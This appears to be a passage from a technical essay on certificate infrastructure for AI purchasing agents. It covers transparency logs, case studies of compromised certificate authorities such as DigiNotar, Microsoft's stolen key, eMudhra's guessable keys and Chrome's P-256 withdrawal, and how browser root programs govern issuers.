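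In early December 2026, MTCs were close to launch but not yet in general use. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a trial with Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backs up every MTC. Google plans the first public MTCs for early 2027 and wants to start admitting more CAs in the third quarter of that year. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue MTCs by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Let's Encrypt (2026) has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to move from tests to production by the end of 2027. Apple has also committed to MTCs, and its rules include three cosignatures and a seven-day validity period, according to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026).

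Fina's first certificate for 1.1.1.1 went unreported for 18 months. MTCs wouldn't have made anyone read Fina's entries, and they could make such late discovery harder because operators may delete old entries to keep the logs small. Chrome's test programme requires operators to keep entries available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires (Clements, 2026, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*). The entry for a seven-day certificate could therefore disappear after three weeks, unless a monitor had saved a copy.

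### A transparency log for agents

Sharif, whose certificate profile for agents was discussed earlier, has also proposed a version of CT for agents. In *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual IETF draft from April, each organization runs a CA for its own agents. The CA must submit every agent certificate to at least one Agent Transparency Log and include the log's signed timestamp. Relying parties must reject certificates without a timestamp. Organizations are supposed to watch the logs for unauthorized agents in their own domains, while monitors are supposed to look for new domains that deceptively resemble existing ones.

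If a fraudster obtained a false certificate for an agent at manufacturer.example, the supplier would reject it unless it was in a log, where the manufacturer could find it. This protection is useful, and an automated system can check timestamps as easily as a browser can. But the current draft wouldn't help with a first order, because it tells relying parties to reject agents from any organization they haven't set up in advance.

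The log operators must also be independent of the CAs. In the draft's sample certificate, the issuer and the log both carry the name of Sharif's company, CyberSecAI, which shows how easily that independence could be lost.

Volume is a bigger difficulty. Agent certificates last an hour by default, and agents should renew them halfway through. That makes 48 log entries per agent per day, so a million agents would create:

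1,000,000 × 48 × 365 ≈ 17.5 billion entries a year

This is almost four times the growth of the web's logs in 2019. Deleting entries after 14 days would keep storage manageable. A log would then hold about 670 million entries at a time, and an inclusion proof would still need only 30 hashes. But monitors would have to read all 48 million new entries every day, and nearly all would be routine renewals.

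Short lifetimes also make alerts less useful. Sharif recommends that logs publish a new signed root every 60 seconds, but few companies could investigate an unfamiliar certificate before it expired an hour later. The log would be more useful for exposing a compromised issuer, because a fraudster would need a new certificate every hour to continue, and each one would add an entry to the log until someone cut the issuer off.

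Public logging would also expose more under this draft than under Sharif's certificate profile, which has no field for a spending limit. The draft's sample includes a limit of £1,000 per transaction and £5,000 a day, the payment service the agent may use, and the responsible person's email address. If the purchasing agent had a certificate like this, a supplier could look up its spending limit before quoting a price, and competitors could see which suppliers' ordering systems the agent was allowed to use. Vague names, which Sharif suggests here too, wouldn't hide the limits.

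A log could instead publish only the domain name and a hash of each certificate. The manufacturer could compare the hashes with its own records, while outsiders would learn only how many certificates it had. But other monitors could no longer spot suspicious contents, such as an unusually high limit.

### Logging issuers instead of agents

It seems better to log only the organizations' issuing certificates, not those of individual agents. Suppose the manufacturer has an intermediate CA that can sign only for manufacturer.example. Sharif's draft lets the certificate for such a CA last one to five years. If 100,000 companies each replaced theirs annually, the log would gain 100,000 entries a year, which monitors could read easily. If a fraudster tricked a higher-level CA into approving a second issuer for manufacturer.example, that issuer's certificate would stand out in the log. Anyone reading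 the log could tell that the manufacturer uses agents, but not how many it has or with whom they trade.

A public log wouldn't reveal the theft of the manufacturer's own issuing key, because the thief could create any number of purchasing agents without adding an entry. The manufacturer could keep a private log of the certificates it issues, but a thief working elsewhere wouldn't write to it. For a $40,000 order, the supplier could send a confirmation to the manufacturer's purchasing department, at an address it had found independently. The manufacturer would then hear about a false order within a day or so, which would be too slow for agents that buy data thousands of times an hour.

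Companies that publish their agents' keys on their own websites already get some protection from CT. If an attacker obtained a false website certificate for manufacturer.example, the certificate would appear in the CT logs, provided that the supplier's software accepted only certificates with timestamps from those logs. But an attacker who broke into the website and edited the key file wouldn't need a new certificate, so CT wouldn't detect the attack. Logging each change to the key file would expose such edits, and would add few entries if the agents shared one long-lived key.

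### Does transparency only move trust around?

Hardman objects that CT redistributes administrative trust rather than eliminating it. Browser users still depend on CAs, and now also on log operators, monitors of uneven quality, and the browser makers that decide which logs to accept. Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that in 2019 Apple and Google accepted logs from only five operators, including Google itself.

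Hardman prefers KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), in which an identifier is a hash derived from its owner's first public key. The owner keeps a signed history of later key changes. Servers called *witnesses* store copies, and programs called *watchers* compare them. If an owner signs two conflicting histories, anyone can verify the contradiction from the signatures, without needing a list of approved logs.

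The objection is accurate, but CT's extra layers still have value. A CA could once issue a false certificate in secret by itself, but now it needs help from log operators to make browsers accept a hidden one. Hardman agrees that CT has made CAs more accountable, and that KERI too can detect cheating only if people run watchers.

As with the decentralized identifiers described earlier, the supplier can't tell from a KERI identifier which company is behind it. Hardman accepts that attributes, which would include a company's name, still depend on administrators. A first order would therefore require an issuer, which could make the same mistakes as a CA. KERI would be more useful from the second order on, when the supplier could confirm it was dealing with the same party even if the keys had changed.

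## Recovering from a compromised issuer or a broken algorithm

When a monitor finds a false certificate, the CA can revoke it. This isn't enough if a thief has the CA's signing key, because the thief can immediately sign another certificate. Short certificate lifetimes don't help much either, since the thief can keep signing until relying parties stop accepting the key. If the signature algorithm is broken, an attacker can forge certificates without stealing a key.

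Recovering from such a failure takes five tasks:

1. learn that a key or an algorithm is no longer safe;
2. block the bad keys in relying parties' software;
3. find what those keys signed;
4. replace honest users' credentials;
5. decide whether the issuer may return.

The table compares four cases. An intruder took over the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011, and a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to read other organizations' email in 2023. In October 2026, a researcher showed that anyone could guess eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. That December, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, a common type of signing key.

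| Task | DigiNotar | Microsoft | eMudhra | P-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | From a user in Iran, after seven weeks | From a customer's logs, after about a month | From a researcher, after 17 months | From Google's notice, 102 days ahead |
| Block | Browser updates over several days | Changes to Microsoft's own services | Chrome in 100 minutes, some server software days later | Chrome, from March 15, 2027 |
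| Find | 531 certificates, probably not all | Mailboxes traced through logs | Nothing in public logs | 340 CA certificates |
| Replace | Government agencies changed CAs | New tokens, automatically | Customers moving to other CAs | Renewal under other CA keys |
| Return | Bankrupt within weeks | Never excluded | Leaving the business | All issuers may stay |

### DigiNotar's missing records

Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the DigiNotar break-in. Most of these dates come from its interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). The July 1 date comes from its final report, as quoted in Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* (2012).

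| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | The intruder controls DigiNotar's public web servers |
| July 1 | The intruder reaches the network that contains the CA servers |
| July 10 | The intruder creates the first false certificate, for Google's domains |
| July 19–29 | DigiNotar finds and revokes 333 false certificates |
| August 4 | Heavy use of a false Google certificate begins in Iran |
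| August 27 | A user in Iran posts about a warning in Chrome |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes that certificate |

The sources conflict on when DigiNotar first noticed the breach. The timeline at the end of Prins's report gives June 19, but its main text gives July 19, as does the final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). July seems more likely, at least for the discovery of false certificates, because none existed in June.

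DigiNotar then did not disclose the break-in for almost six weeks. Browser makers could have protected people in Iran during that time if they had known. Chrome warned the user only because Google had built a list of its own sites' legitimate keys into the browser, a protection that few other sites had.

Investigators eventually counted 531 false certificates, so DigiNotar seems to have missed about 200 in July. The Google certificate used in Iran did not appear in the CA's records. DigiNotar's status server made matters worse because, as was usual, it returned "good" for any serial number the CA had not revoked, even one missing from its records. On September 1, DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for every certificate it could not match to a record. Frantzen (2011), in *DigiNotar audit*, warned readers to stop relying on DigiNotar's published revocation lists, since a list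 can include only known certificates.

The status server's logs did help identify the victims. Browsers that received the false Google certificate had checked its status with DigiNotar, and more than 99% of the internet addresses behind those checks were in Iran. The total was 298,140 addresses in the final report, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. These people were still at risk after the certificate was revoked, because anyone who had intercepted a Gmail session could have copied the login cookie and kept reading the account. Prins therefore advised users in Iran to log out and change their passwords.

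Fox-IT could not establish everything the intruder had signed, because the logs were on the CA servers and the intruder had controlled all eight. Someone had altered the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that the intruder had signed nothing. DigiNotar kept its private keys in special hardware that staff activated with smartcards, but it had no records of when they had done so. Such records could have narrowed down when the intruder was able to sign.

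All of DigiNotar's CA servers, including the one for its root, belonged to a single Windows domain with a weak administrator password. DigiNotar therefore had no clearly safe key higher up the chain to start again from.

### The effect on Dutch government services

DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government's system, PKIoverheid. The government at first vouched for these certificates, so browser makers blocked only DigiNotar's others, according to Securelist. Fox-IT then found traces of the intruder on the government CA server. It found no proof of false government certificates but could not rule them out.

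The journal article *DigiNotar* (2013) recounts that the interior minister announced the problem at an emergency press conference in the middle of the night on September 2. The state withdrew its trust in all of DigiNotar's certificates and took control of the company's operations. *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011) reported the takeover the next day. Agencies had to get replacement certificates from other CAs. Ministers suggested leniency for people who could not file their taxes on time. According to a reader's comment under Frantzen's post, they also asked Microsoft to delay, in the Netherlands only, the update that would block DigiNotar.

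If the comment is accurate, that request shows how a slow fourth task can delay the second. The government had no replacements ready, so blocking the bad issuer would also have cut off legitimate services. The damage went beyond websites for citizens. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* stressed that government bodies also relied on these certificates to exchange data with each other, which is closer to what agents do.

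### One Microsoft key, many organizations

An identity provider's signing key can be as dangerous as a CA's if stolen. Starting in May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had obtained a Microsoft key that signed tokens for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, which let them make a token for a user without the user's password or a second check on the user's phone.

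The key should have worked only for consumers. But Microsoft's email service did not properly check which accounts a key could vouch for, so it accepted tokens from the consumer key for business and government mailboxes. A safe check has two parts:

Verify(*pk*, token, *s*) = accept

*pk* is authorized to sign for the user's organization

The forged tokens passed the signature check, but the authorization check was flawed. SPIFFE builds the authorization check into federation by tying each set of keys to one trust domain.

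In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, blamed the intrusion on a "cascade of avoidable errors" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had not automated the process by 2023. The Board also found that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and did not correct it until March 2024, although it had known for months that it lacked evidence for that explanation.

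The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, after the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from that department alone. It relied on detailed mailbox logs that came only with a more expensive subscription, and victims without those logs had little chance of noticing the intrusion.

Once Microsoft understood what had happened, it could block the key fairly easily. It ran both the identity provider and the email service, so by the end of June it had stopped accepting the key, and customers did not have to install anything. Users received new tokens as they signed in. But the theft had been so damaging because Microsoft ran both services, which also meant that customers could not realistically exclude it as an issuer without losing their email. A company that hosts agents for thousands of manufacturers could limit the damage from a stolen key by signing with a different key for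 each customer.

### eMudhra's guessable keys

At eMudhra, nobody had to break in. Its eight weak keys were meant for P-384, a type of elliptic-curve key in which the private key is a random number *d* of about 116 digits. The public key is:

*pk* = *d* × *G*

The public key is *pk* = *d* × *G*, where *d* is the private key, *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on the curve, and × is a special kind of multiplication. Computing *pk* from *d* is easy, but working backwards is infeasible if *d* is large and random. eMudhra's values of *d* ranged from 4 to 237. According to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026), anyone could find *d* in less than a second by computing 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate.

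Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026) uses eMudhra's own account to trace the error to April 2025. During a test, a faulty script created extra key pairs with labels similar to those of the intended pairs. eMudhra then put the weak public keys in eight certificates, six for websites and two for software.

A warning came within weeks. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, an incident report from June 2025, describes six revocation lists with invalid signatures. eMudhra had signed the lists with the intended keys, which did not match the weak ones in the certificates. It re-signed the lists with the weak keys and closed the incident as a process mistake. The signatures now matched, so automated checks found no further errors, and the weak keys remained trusted for another 16 months.

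The response in October 2026 was much faster. Chrome's team received the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday, October 17, and blocked the six website keys by 19:45. Mozilla finished blocking them in Firefox about three hours after receiving its own report. eMudhra had revoked all eight certificates by the next morning.

Chrome blocked the keys rather than individual certificates. This mattered because Sectigo had cross-signed eMudhra's intermediates, so blocking only the versions signed by eMudhra's root would have left the others usable. Chrome's rule is instead:

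reject the chain if *H*(*pk*) is on the blocklist for any CA key in it

Here *H*(*pk*) is a hash of the public key. A single entry covers every certificate containing that key, including any that nobody has found yet. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) adds that Chrome users did not have to install an update or restart the browser.

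Server software was much slower to respond. Three days after the report, Generator Labs found that the common tools curl and Python, on a standard installation of Enterprise Linux 9, still accepted a test site that relied on one of the compromised CAs. Go programs needed rebuilding, and Python programs could use either of two trust lists, so administrators had to update both. A temporary fix for Enterprise Linux blocked an old Sectigo root as well as eMudhra's, which risked rejecting legitimate sites that depended on the Sectigo root.

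Chrome found no certificates under the six website keys in the public logs, which is good evidence that nobody used the keys against browsers that require logging. But curl, Python and Go accept unlogged certificates, so a forgery aimed at them might have left no trace.

### Distrust from a set date

eMudhra had two roots in Chrome. The weak keys were all under one of them, called G3, which Chrome removed entirely. The other, G1, had no known weak keys beneath it. But eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys convincingly enough to rule out further problems, according to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

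For G1, Chrome therefore added a condition based on the timestamps that certificates carry from Certificate Transparency logs:

earliest log timestamp ≤ November 16, 2026, 23:59:59 UTC

Certificates logged by then keep working until they expire. Chrome rejects newer ones unless a user or company has chosen to trust the root. CAs may now issue certificates for at most 200 days, so the last accepted ones should expire in early June 2027. eMudhra has announced that it is leaving the global website certificate business and moving its customers to other CAs.

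A certificate also contains a start date, but the CA writes it, so a dishonest CA or a thief with its key could backdate new certificates. They would need help from the log operators to backdate a log timestamp. Investigators can also search the logs for false certificates from before the cutoff and block them one by one.

Distrusting only certificates issued after a cutoff date makes it easier to remove a very large CA. If Chrome dropped Let's Encrypt's roots overnight, visitors would see warnings at hundreds of millions of sites, and Google might well decide to tolerate a serious risk instead. With a cutoff date, no existing site has to break that day, so the threat of distrust is more believable. It still isn't clear that the other CAs could take over more than 700 million websites as their 90-day certificates ran out, which would mean nearly 8 million a day on average.

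A cutoff makes sense only if most of the earlier certificates are probably good. When Google knew that anyone could use the six weak keys, it blocked them immediately. Software that doesn't check log timestamps can't apply a cutoff, so it has to either keep accepting a root or reject every certificate under it.

Agents would gain less from this method, because their credentials may last only an hour. If suppliers stopped accepting new credentials from an issuer today, its customers' agents would stop working within the hour. To avoid this, the suppliers would have to announce the cutoff weeks ahead, which would be unsafe if a thief had the issuer's key.

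### Withdrawing P-256

An algorithm can become unsafe even if every issuer has protected its keys. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about findings that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not name the systems. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published the methods.

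The agencies want organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI found that their discoveries don't affect those standards. Both companies have moved up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027.

On December 3, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting CA keys that use P-256, an elliptic curve smaller than P-384, on March 15, 2027. The deadline is not evidence of what the AI companies found, because Google did not explain why it singled out P-256 and may simply be following NSA guidance. Martin (2026) points out in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that an older NSA standard has never permitted the curve.

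Chrome's rule covers roots and intermediates but, for now, not websites' own keys. Starting with CAs is sensible because someone who worked out a CA's private key could impersonate any site, while a website's key would let them impersonate only that site. Google still encourages site owners to replace their P-256 keys.

If an algorithm failed completely, the third task would become almost impossible. Anyone could forge signatures under any issuer's name and with any date, and no issuer would have a record of the forgeries. Log timestamps would not settle the dates if the logs used the same algorithm. Changing issuers would not help unless the new issuer used a different algorithm. It is therefore much better to withdraw an algorithm before anyone can attack it in practice.

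### The value of a second chain

Hurst counted the CA certificates that Chrome's new rule affects in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026). He found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's program. About 23% of all unexpired website certificates depend on these 340. Google estimates about 25%.

The table breaks down that 23% by owner and shows how many intermediates each owner has on P-256 and how many on larger elliptic curves, which Chrome will still accept.

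| CA owner | Percentage points of all certificates | P-256 intermediates | Intermediates on larger curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2 | 9 | 0 |
| Sectigo | 5.8 | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0 | 4 | 48 |
| Five others together | Under 0.1 | 76 | 90 |

SSL.com may be able to switch to one of its many intermediates. Google Trust Services, the CA with the most certificates to move, has none on a larger curve. Hurst's figures leave out chains that use RSA, an older algorithm that Chrome will also accept, so Google Trust Services may still have an alternative. But its customers whose software needs elliptic-curve certificates would have to wait for it to set up a new chain.

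The time for this is shorter than the deadline suggests. A CA that wants its customers to renew on their normal schedule must switch chains by:

switch date = deadline − certificate lifetime

Any 90-day certificate issued from a P-256 CA after December 15, 2026, only 12 days after Google's announcement, would need early replacement. Hurst expects nearly all existing certificates to expire before the deadline and most website owners to notice nothing. Short lifetimes help here, provided the issuer has an alternative to switch to.

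Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, defends its original choice of the P-256 curve. P-256 signatures are smaller and faster to check than P-384 signatures, and the larger curve seemed to offer little extra protection against quantum computers, which experts expected to break both curves at about the same time. Two chains that rely on similar mathematics could fail together, so an issuer for agents would do better to prepare a spare chain that uses a different kind of algorithm.

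### KERI's precommitted next key

KERI, the system of identifiers with signed key histories, makes its users choose a replacement key before they need one. The manufacturer generates two key pairs. It publishes its current public key, *pk*₁, and a hash of the next one:

commitment = *H*(*pk*₂)

To change keys, the manufacturer reveals *pk*₂, signs the change with the matching private key *sk*₂, and publishes a hash of *pk*₃. The supplier accepts the change only if the hash of *pk*₂ matches the earlier commitment and the signature is valid.

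A thief who copies the current private key, *sk*₁, can sign orders as the manufacturer but can't take over its identifier, because that requires *sk*₂, which the manufacturer can keep offline. The manufacturer can also change keys when no CA is operating, whereas a company with an ordinary certificate needs an issuer to certify its new key.

Precommitment has several limits:

- The supplier will accept the thief's orders until it learns of the change.
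- If the manufacturer loses *sk*₂, it can't replace its key.
- If a thief copies both private keys, perhaps because the manufacturer stored them on the same server, the thief can take over the identifier permanently.
- A faulty generator like eMudhra's could make both keys guessable. The hash would not hide a three-digit private key, because a thief could hash 1 × *G*, 2 × *G* and so on until one matched the commitment.

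The hash would give some protection if an attacker learned to compute private keys from public ones, because *pk*₂ stays hidden until the manufacturer uses it. But if *pk*₂ relied on the same broken algorithm, the attacker could compute *sk*₂ as soon as the manufacturer revealed *pk*₂, then publish a competing change. KERI's witnesses keep the first version they see, which favours the manufacturer but doesn't guarantee that they will keep its version. The manufacturer would be safer committing to a next key that uses a different algorithm.

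An issuer could use precommitment for its own signing key too. This would let it recover control after a theft, but would not show which signatures the thief had made with the old key.

### Preparing an issuer of agent credentials

An issuer for agents should keep its root offline, as website CAs normally do, so that it can safely approve a new intermediate if someone steals an old one's key. DigiNotar's intruder had administrative access to the root's server, which made this kind of repair unsafe. The issuer should also keep its logs on separate systems, so that an intruder can't erase the record of what they signed.

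Operators also need a spare issuer in case the whole issuing company fails. The spare should already have checked the operator's identity, and suppliers' software should already accept its root. This makes recovery faster, but suppliers would then accept credentials from two companies that attackers could break into. At an illustrative rate of 0.1% a year for each issuer, a spare raises the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 0.1% to about 0.2%. Suppliers can reduce the extra risk by accepting each issuer only for the operators that have registered with it.

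Software must be able to change algorithms without a redesign. Somebody also has to set a date when the supplier will stop accepting the old algorithm, as Google did for P-256. Until then, an attacker will keep using the old algorithm, even if the supplier supports a new one.

The supplier's software also needs a trust list that someone can update remotely. It could fetch a signed list of blocked keys every ten minutes, and stop accepting orders automatically if it has not received a current list for an hour. The list's signature should not depend on an issuer or algorithm that the list may have to block. Whoever signs the list could block honest companies, by mistake or under pressure, so the signing key needs as much protection as a root key.

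Issuers should practise replacing credentials in bulk. Microsoft's experience suggests that a procedure staff perform rarely and by hand can cause an outage, and that people then become afraid to use it. Replacing credentials for a million agents would take a little under three hours at 100 a second, and more than two days at 5 a second. Agents with one-hour credentials would stop working in either case, but for much longer at the slower rate. An issuer could safely find the limits on its replacement speed by moving a small share of real customers to the spare chain every week.

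### An issuer fails during an open order

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses a commercial issuer. The supplier accepts the $40,000 order on Monday morning, buys the metal and plans to start cutting on Wednesday. At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the issuer announces that someone stole one of its intermediate keys and that it doesn't know when.

The supplier's software receives the updated blocklist and refuses new orders under that key. Monday's order is harder to judge, because if the key was stolen before Monday, a fraudster could have made the credential and placed the order. The supplier's records show when the order arrived, but this helps only if the issuer can establish that its key was still safe at that time.

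If the manufacturer has registered with a spare issuer, the two firms can settle the matter as follows:

1. The supplier puts the order on hold before cutting any metal.
2. The manufacturer's agent gets a new certificate from the spare issuer. It can keep its own key pair, because the theft of the issuer's key doesn't reveal the agent's private key.
3. The manufacturer signs a new spending token, and the agent signs a confirmation that contains the original order number and a digest of the order.
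4. The supplier checks the new certificate up to the spare issuer's root and compares the company's registration number with the one on the original order.
5. If the token is valid and the digest matches, the supplier releases the original order.

The confirmation must refer to the original order number. Otherwise, the supplier's software might treat it as a second order and make 10,000 housings.

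The registration number alone isn't enough for Step 4, because a fraudster who placed Monday's order would have copied the real manufacturer's number. The fraudster would also need a certificate in the manufacturer's name from the spare issuer. The manufacturer should register with that issuer beforehand, because the issuer would be receiving thousands of urgent requests that afternoon and might skip some checks.

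If there is no spare issuer, the supplier can call the manufacturer's purchasing department on a number it has found independently. This works well for one order, but 300 open orders under the same issuer would take 50 hours of staff time at 10 minutes a call. The supplier could call first about the most expensive orders and those closest to production, and leave the rest on hold.

If the agent's signature algorithm were broken instead, the agent would need a new key pair as well as a new certificate. The original signature would also be much weaker evidence, because the manufacturer could later argue that someone forged it. The supplier should therefore ask for a new signature under another algorithm while the old algorithm is still secure, especially for orders that may take months to deliver or lead to a dispute over quality.

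## How existing roots of trust are governed

Whoever signs the supplier's list of blocked keys can cut off any issuer within minutes, whether it is compromised or honest. A few makers of browsers and operating systems hold that power on the web. Unmitigated Risk distinguishes the chain of signatures, which ends at a root certificate, from the chain of accountability, which explains why software accepts that root and when it stops accepting it.

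Accountability depends on four powers:

| Power | Who holds it on the web | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | The CA/Browser Forum, and each root program in its own policy | Forum ballots need votes from both CAs and browser makers |
| Admitting issuers | Each root program | Other programs may decide differently |
| Auditing issuers | Firms that the CAs hire | Root programs can reject an audit |
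| Removing issuers | Each root program | Removal can break websites |

### Rules and admission

The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements are the minimum rules for website certificates. A ballot to change them passes only if two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers support it, so either group can block a change. But the Forum can't put a CA into a browser or take one out. CAs follow its rules because the root programs require them to, and the programs can add rules of their own.

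In 2019 the Forum voted on whether to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted supported the cut, but nearly two-thirds of the voting CAs opposed it, so the ballot failed. A few months later, Apple announced that its software would reject longer-lived certificates issued from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. No CA could sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone, so the CAs' veto had little effect. This may partly explain why none of them opposed 47-day certificates in 2025.

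Each program also decides which CAs to admit. Purushothaman and colleagues compared these admission processes in 2022. Mozilla discusses applications on a public forum, where anyone can raise concerns, including about a government's record on surveillance or human rights. Microsoft publishes detailed requirements but decides privately, and Apple publishes the least. Ubuntu and Android mostly copy Mozilla's list, so Mozilla's decisions also affect many people who don't use Firefox.

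The programs' root stores differ considerably. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla together trusted 503 root certificates, but only 123 were in all three stores. Microsoft's store had 61 government certificates, compared with 11 in Apple's and 9 in Mozilla's.

### Audits that the CAs pay for

All four programs require regular audits by an accredited outside firm, usually under a standard called WebTrust or its European equivalent. Unmitigated Risk points out several weaknesses in these audits. The auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists. They check a small sample of the evidence that the CA supplies, and the CA pays them. An annual audit also covers only past activity, and the CA's systems may change thousands of times between audits.

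Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* (2025) puts the share of certificates reviewed at roughly 3%, and argues that repeated audits should have caught at least one of the 12 certificates that Fina wrongly issued for 1.1.1.1. That seems too hard on the auditors. If each certificate had an independent 3% chance of selection, the chance of missing all 12 would be:

0.97^12 ≈ 69%

Auditors who check a sample of certificates are likely to miss a handful of false ones, which may be all an attacker needs. Sampling works better for finding mistakes that affect thousands of certificates, provided the auditor recognizes them.

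Hurst wants CAs to produce technical evidence as well. In his design, one program checks the applicant and another holds the signing key, and each runs in protected hardware that attests to the software it is running. The signing program checks the first program's attestation and decision before it signs. The CA publishes the source code, so outsiders can confirm which code issued a certificate and which policy it applied. This would show much more than an annual sample. But relying parties would have to trust the hardware maker, and Hurst still wants auditors to judge whether the published policy is sensible.

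### Symantec

Symantec was the largest certificate authority (CA) in 2013, with 34% of certificates. In 2015 its employees were found to have issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google kept Symantec as a trusted CA but required it to log all its new certificates publicly from June 2016.

In January 2017, Symantec was found to have issued more certificates that the domains' owners had not requested, according to *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017). *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the investigation began with 127 certificates and grew to 30,000. Symantec called the larger number exaggerated and admitted to only 127. The 30,000 came from partner companies that Symantec had allowed to approve applications without proper supervision. Many of those certificates may have been accurate, but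 nobody could rely on the checks behind them.

Under Google's first proposal, in March 2017, each Chrome release starting with Chrome 59 that June would have rejected Symantec certificates above a certain age, initially 33 months, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Chrome would also have stopped showing company names from Symantec's Extended Validation certificates.

After months of public debate, Google settled on a slower plan, which it set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the phases. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after December 1, 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, which Chromium considered the most at risk. Symantec did not have to log all its certificates before then, so outsiders could not easily examine them. Chrome 70 rejected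 the rest in October 2018, about 21 months after the first reports.

In 2017, Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in the company. DigiCert issued replacement certificates to Symantec's customers from its own systems.

### Entrust

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) reports that Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, had had persistent technical problems since 2020. In March 2024 Entrust found that more than 26,000 of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. It kept issuing them for a time, and it missed the Forum's deadline for revoking them, partly because customers said they needed longer.

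On June 27, 2024, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. Google cited years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. It first set the change for November 1, then moved it to November 12 to match a Chrome release. Mozilla announced its own cutoff about a month after Google's.

Chrome based its cutoff on log dates, as it later did for eMudhra, so existing certificates kept working. Google acknowledged that website owners could gain time by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the cutoff. A certificate issued on November 11 could have lasted until mid-December 2025.

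Wilkinson (2024), Entrust's chief executive, wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that he was disappointed but accepted that Entrust had to improve. He blamed a misreading of the Forum's rules. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes him as telling customers that the events had "no security implications".

He was probably right about the certificates, since a missing link doesn't help an impostor. But root programs see only a little of what happens inside a CA, so they judge how it would handle a serious mistake by how it handles small ones. eMudhra, for example, dismissed the first sign of its guessable keys as a process mistake.

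| | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of certificates | 34% in 2013, under 10% by mid-2017 | 2.4% in 2013, 0.24% in mid-2017 |
| Google's first public proposal | March 2017 | June 2024 |
| Cutoff for new certificates | December 2017 | November 2024 |
| Last old certificates stop working in Chrome | October 2018 | About December 2025, through expiry |
| Certificate business | Sold to DigiCert in 2017 | Sold to Sectigo in 2025 |

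The shares come from *New Directions for Trust in the Certificate Authority Ecosystem* (2018). Its 2017 figure for Symantec includes DigiCert's own certificates. The shares understate Symantec's importance because it served many busy sites. Google cited Firefox data in which Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of all certificate checks.

In 2025 Google also stopped accepting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again citing compliance failures and unkept promises.

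### Why removal works less well on the largest CAs

A website certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly worthless, so removal can destroy a CA's business. Suppose the business is worth *V*, and the owner could still sell it for *P* after a removal. Let *q* be the probability that persistent rule-breaking leads to removal, and *c* what the CA saves by breaking the rules. The threat deters a CA that cares only about money if:

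*q* × (*V* − *P*) > *c*

A small CA might be worth $20 million, or $5 million if sold after removal. If *q* is 50%, its expected loss is $7.5 million. A large CA might be worth $2 billion, or $1 billion after removal. It has far more to lose, but if *q* is only 0.5%, its expected loss is $5 million. These numbers are invented, but Symantec's $950 million sale shows that *P* can be large.

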